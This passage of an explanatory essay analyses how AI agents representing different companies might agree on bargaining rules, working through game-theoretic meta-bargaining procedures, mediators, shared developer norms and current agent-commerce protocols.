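|---|---|---|---|
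| 1 | 10 | 6.67, 3.33 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 5.71, 4.29 | 5, 5 |
| 3 | 5.71 | 5.33, 4.67 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 5.16, 4.84 | 5, 5 |

Each round cuts the distance between the two rules by slightly more than half. Agent 1's demand falls towards 5 because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on the most that Agent 1 could get, and each removal lowers that maximum. The Nash rule satisfies the independence axiom, so its choice stays the same when the procedure removes outcomes that it did not pick. Only Agent 1's demand changes, so the process ends at the Nash outcome.

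Agent 1's company therefore gains nothing by naming the rule that favours it. If both companies named the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Agent 2 would get 3.33, and its company could raise this to 5 by naming the Nash rule instead. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* shows more generally that the Nash rule is the only one that both parties can name in equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

The theorem covers rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry (a form of impartiality) and risk sensitivity, which means that a party never loses because its counterpart has become more averse to risk. Van Damme also proves that the outcomes these rules select in a given problem form an unbroken range. In the example, each division between (5, 5) and (6.67, 3.33) has some rule in this class that supports it, so a company that wants 5.8 units can cite a rule that meets all four conditions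 and awards it that amount.

### What the procedure leaves out

A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could object to step 4. They would say that Agent 1 deserves more because it could have used all 10 units, and that this is still true after the procedure removes those outcomes. Agent 1's company would have to apply its rule as if the removed outcomes had never been possible. If it kept applying the rule to the original problem, it would demand 6.67 in every round and the agents would never agree. The dispute over the independence axiom therefore becomes a dispute over whether the procedure is fair.

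The theorem also doesn't cover the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, because neither is scale invariant. This matters in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, where always playing B gives (4, 1) and always playing S gives (2, 2). All the rules that the theorem does cover choose the fair coin there, so parties who favour different ones still agree on the outcome. But if Agent 1's company names the utilitarian rule and Agent 2's names the egalitarian rule, Agent 1 demands 4 and Agent 2 demands 2. Each demand is already the highest payoff that the agent can get, so the procedure removes nothing and the clash repeats forever.

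*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different procedure without that restriction. Any number of parties can take part, each can name any rule, and the result again supports the Nash rule. In the asymmetric game, the Nash rule selects the fair coin, to which the utilitarian and egalitarian companies can both still object. Such a procedure replaces the two companies' principles with a third that neither holds, rather than finding a compromise between them.

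Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out in *A note on van Damme's mechanism* that van Damme's procedure can also waste part of the gains. Suppose each company in the first example names the rule that is worse for itself. Agent 1 demands 5 under the Nash rule and Agent 2 demands 3.33 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The demands are compatible, so each agent gets what it asked for and 1.67 units go to nobody. Companies that name rules only to increase their own payoff would avoid this, but companies that sincerely hold these principles might not. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified procedure that reaches the same conclusions as van Damme's and has better properties.

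### Choosing the procedure

The companies first have to agree on the procedure, and other procedures favour other rules. According to the 2003 paper *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the equilibrium property that the Nash rule had under the original. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, then changed Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian rule has that property. The table shows what each favoured rule selects in the two examples.

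| Procedure | Rule it favours | Division of 10 units | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | 5, 5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Chun's | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67, 3.33 | 3, 1.5 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's change to Chun's | Egalitarian | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

In the division of 10 units, Agent 1's company would want Chun's procedure and Agent 2's company would want van Damme's. The results of the two procedures differ by 1.67 units, the same difference as when the companies disagreed about the rule.

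The companies could look for a procedure that treats their rules more evenly. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes one that improves the disagreement outcome at each step until nothing is left to divide. Suppose that each step guarantees each agent the lower of the two payoffs that the rules give it. In the example, Agent 1 gets at least 5 under either rule and Agent 2 at least 3.33. That leaves 1.67 units, which both rules divide equally because either agent could use them all. The result is (5.83, 4.17), so Agent 1 has gained 0.83 by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead of the Nash rule. A procedure that gives weight to both rules also rewards a company for choosing a rule that favours it, a problem that van Damme's procedure avoids.

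Torges argues that AI systems can't escape such problems by becoming more intelligent, because there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". Any choice of rule favours one side, so the agents must also agree on how to choose, and that agreement favours one side too.

### Is the regress harmful in practice?

More levels also mean more chances to agree. If two companies had an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing at each of three levels, and one agreement was enough to settle everything below it, they would fail only one time in eight. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Agent 1's company prefers Chun's procedure for the same reason it prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so if it won't give way on the rule, it probably won't give way on the procedure either.

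The companies are more likely to agree if they choose a procedure for many future deals before they know which side they will be on. Suppose a company will be Agent 1 in a share r of its deals. Van Damme's procedure gives it 5 units in every deal, while Chun's gives it 6.67 as Agent 1 and 3.33 as Agent 2, an average of about 3.33 + 3.33r. If r is one half, the two procedures give it the same average. If r is 60 per cent, the company slightly prefers Chun's, which gives it 0.33 more per deal, but it would lose about 5 per deal if the companies failed to agree on any procedure.

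Torges expects today's developers to benefit from this kind of ignorance. They don't know how a particular arrangement would affect them, but they do know conflict between their systems would be bad, so their situation is closer to Pure Coordination than to Bach or Stravinsky. Future AI systems may be able to predict exactly who would gain from each arrangement, which would give them more to argue about. The argument is weaker for ordinary commerce, where a supermarket chain, for example, knows it will nearly always be the buyer. Torges concedes that negotiators who don't know what the best outcomes are may settle for one that is worse for everyone.

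Another way to stop the regress is to let a third party choose. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proposes a mechanism that an arbitrator could impose without knowing what the parties want. The mechanism has a proposal and one round of counterproposals, and aims for the outcome that is best for the worse-off party after the parties' payoffs are put on a common scale. The parties no longer need to agree on a procedure, but they do need to accept the arbitrator, who also favours a particular principle of fairness.

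Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example of how much a mediator can decide. Two companies choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If the choices differ, each company loses 2. Without a mediator, the companies may end up in an equilibrium where each chooses at random, and their combined payoff averages about 1.8, compared with 8 when their choices match.

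Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could promise a bonus of 8 to a company that chooses language when the other doesn't. Language is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, so the mediator never has to pay. But the second company gets 3, whereas the same promise for the structured format would have given it 5. A mediator could also toss a fair coin and tell both companies the result, which would give each an average of 4. The coin is easy to defend here because this game is symmetric, unlike the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

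Some procedures may also become focal points. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) cites 21 works that derive the Nash rule from a bargaining game and six that derive the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a well-known game that supports the Nash rule. The parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks end for good. As this risk approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash outcome. If the risk is 10 per cent in the division of 10 units, Agent 1 gets 5.5 when it makes the first offer and 5 when Agent 2 does. If the risk is 1 per cent, Agent 1 gets 5.05 when it makes the first offer.

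Two companies that know nothing about meta-bargaining might therefore reach the Nash outcome by trading offers. This is a practical reason to make it the default. But the calculation requires each side to know the other's payoffs and to expect the other to play its equilibrium strategy. A company that expects its counterpart to give way has no reason to settle for the default.

Agents that can commit themselves may try to settle the procedure by committing to one first. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides bargaining between AI systems into two phases. In the first, each system commits to constraints on how it will bargain, and in the second it bargains under those constraints. One system might commit never to accept less than half, while the other might deliberately avoid learning about such commitments so that they can't influence it. The model does not assume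 that the systems reach an equilibrium. Two systems that each commit early to a different procedure would be in the same position as two rigid agents.

The fallback that DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed for failed negotiations would reduce the harm from such a disagreement. In the division of 10 units, it guarantees each agent its worst Pareto-optimal payoff. This is 5 for Agent 1 but 0 for Agent 2, because one Pareto-optimal division gives Agent 1 everything. Agent 1's company could then hold out for its favourite procedure at little risk, but Agent 2's company could not. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, even when every option would make them all better off.

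### What developers would have to share

Developers could try to agree on norms before they deploy their agents, but they would need to agree on more than a rule of division. Most rules depend on what each side would get without a deal. Each developer has a reason to exaggerate this, so they also need a common way to establish it. If they choose the utilitarian or egalitarian rule, they need common units. They also need a tie-break for cases where the rule allows several outcomes, and a shared view of what counts as a violation and how to respond to it.

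Torges lists several things that developers could share:

- a welfare function, together with policies for identifying and punishing violations;
- a procedure for important negotiations, including a way to combine the two agents' descriptions of the situation;
- instructions for the people who rate an agent's behaviour during training;
- written guidelines on how agents should bargain.

He doubts that developers could coordinate directly on their agents' decision rules, because a trained agent may not store its rule in a form they can read or edit. They would instead have to agree on rewards, training environments or limits on what an agent can learn. This is less precise, since separate runs of the same training method can produce agents that clash, as the LOLA experiments showed. Developers would still have to test the finished agents with each other, in both roles.

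Joint tests could also create norms where no agreement exists. Torges suggests tournaments between the systems of different laboratories, or a requirement to test each new system with those already in use. Under such a requirement, later developers would adapt their systems to the first developer's. This would avoid clashes, but it would let the first developer choose the norm, which would give every developer a reason to hurry.

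### What incentives they have

An agreement on norms needs little enforcement if breaking it only causes a mismatch, as in the repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky. Torges contrasts this with building a single joint system, which would remove bargaining between systems but require developers to merge their teams and agree on the system's goals.

A company that expects to do well without a shared rule has little reason to accept one, which makes it difficult to get everyone to agree. Agents may differ widely in negotiating skill. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents running on Claude models traded books on behalf of the company's staff. When the researchers repeated the trading with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A developer with a stronger model could sell that advantage to its customers, and a fixed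 rule for dividing the gains would reduce it.

A restriction that increases the total gain can still make one side worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two companies that choose models for a contract negotiation, where the second company can also give its agent a tool for checking market prices. In equilibrium, both choose a cheap model, the second company uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the first company's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls to 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company would vote against the ban unless the first compensated it.

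Competition law may be another obstacle. If rival sellers agreed on how their agents should divide gains with customers, they would be agreeing on something close to a price. Torges leaves open how much coordination the law would allow. He suggests standards bodies could host the talks, partly because companies that negotiate over several issues at once can trade a loss on one for a gain on another.

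### What current protocols specify

Companies are already writing common protocols for AI agents that trade, but these mostly cover the form of a transaction. AP2 is a framework for payments by agents. *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026) proposes a standard format for the messages agents exchange in a transaction. *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* (Personal Agent Protocol) covers how an agent finds a company, signs its user in and gets permission to act. Agents using all three could complete a purchase without a misunderstanding, but they would still have to agree on the price.

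Other protocols cover the negotiation itself. AGIRAILS's *Quote negotiation (AIP-2.1)* lets two agents exchange signed counter-offers until one accepts. The service provider sets its own pricing policy, and the sample policy has a minimum of $0.50 and an ideal price of $1.00. If the provider's true minimum were $0.50 and the buyer would pay up to $2.00, a rule that splits the gains equally would set the price at $1.25. The agents would need both figures to apply that rule, but each side has a reason to misstate its own. In Pier39's *nash.v1*, a shopper's agent negotiates with a store's agent, which offers only terms the merchant has authorised in advance.

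The most detailed example comes from advertising. *OpenProposal* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft standard of the same name by IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for the industry. A seller's offer has 71 fields, each marked to show who may change it. A buyer's agent can choose among the seller's options or enter a value within the seller's limits. It can ask for something outside those limits in only three fields: the deadline for materials, the hold on the advertising space, and the guaranteed results. Buyers can also request a custom proposal.

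None of these protocols appears to specify a rule for dividing the gains, but they can affect the division by setting who moves first. Under OpenProposal, the seller normally publishes its terms before the buyer's agent responds, much like an agent that visibly commits to B in Bach or Stravinsky. A buyer with no better alternative does best to accept any terms that beat no deal. This gives the seller an advantage that competition between sellers limits but the standard does not.

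Companies may not even settle on the same format. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol for agent commerce will win. A disagreement about formats is easier to repair than one about fairness, because software can translate between message formats, but translation can't reconcile a demand for 6.67 units with a demand for 5.

Anthropic is reportedly studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, including how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart (凤凰网, *AI帮你讨价还价？*, 2026). It has also reportedly asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side (Colliander, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 2026). Both articles relay a Financial Times report, and Anthropic declined to comment. If it published such norms, other developers could train their agents to recognise and follow them. They might prefer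 this to failed deals, though they would be adopting a standard written by a competitor.
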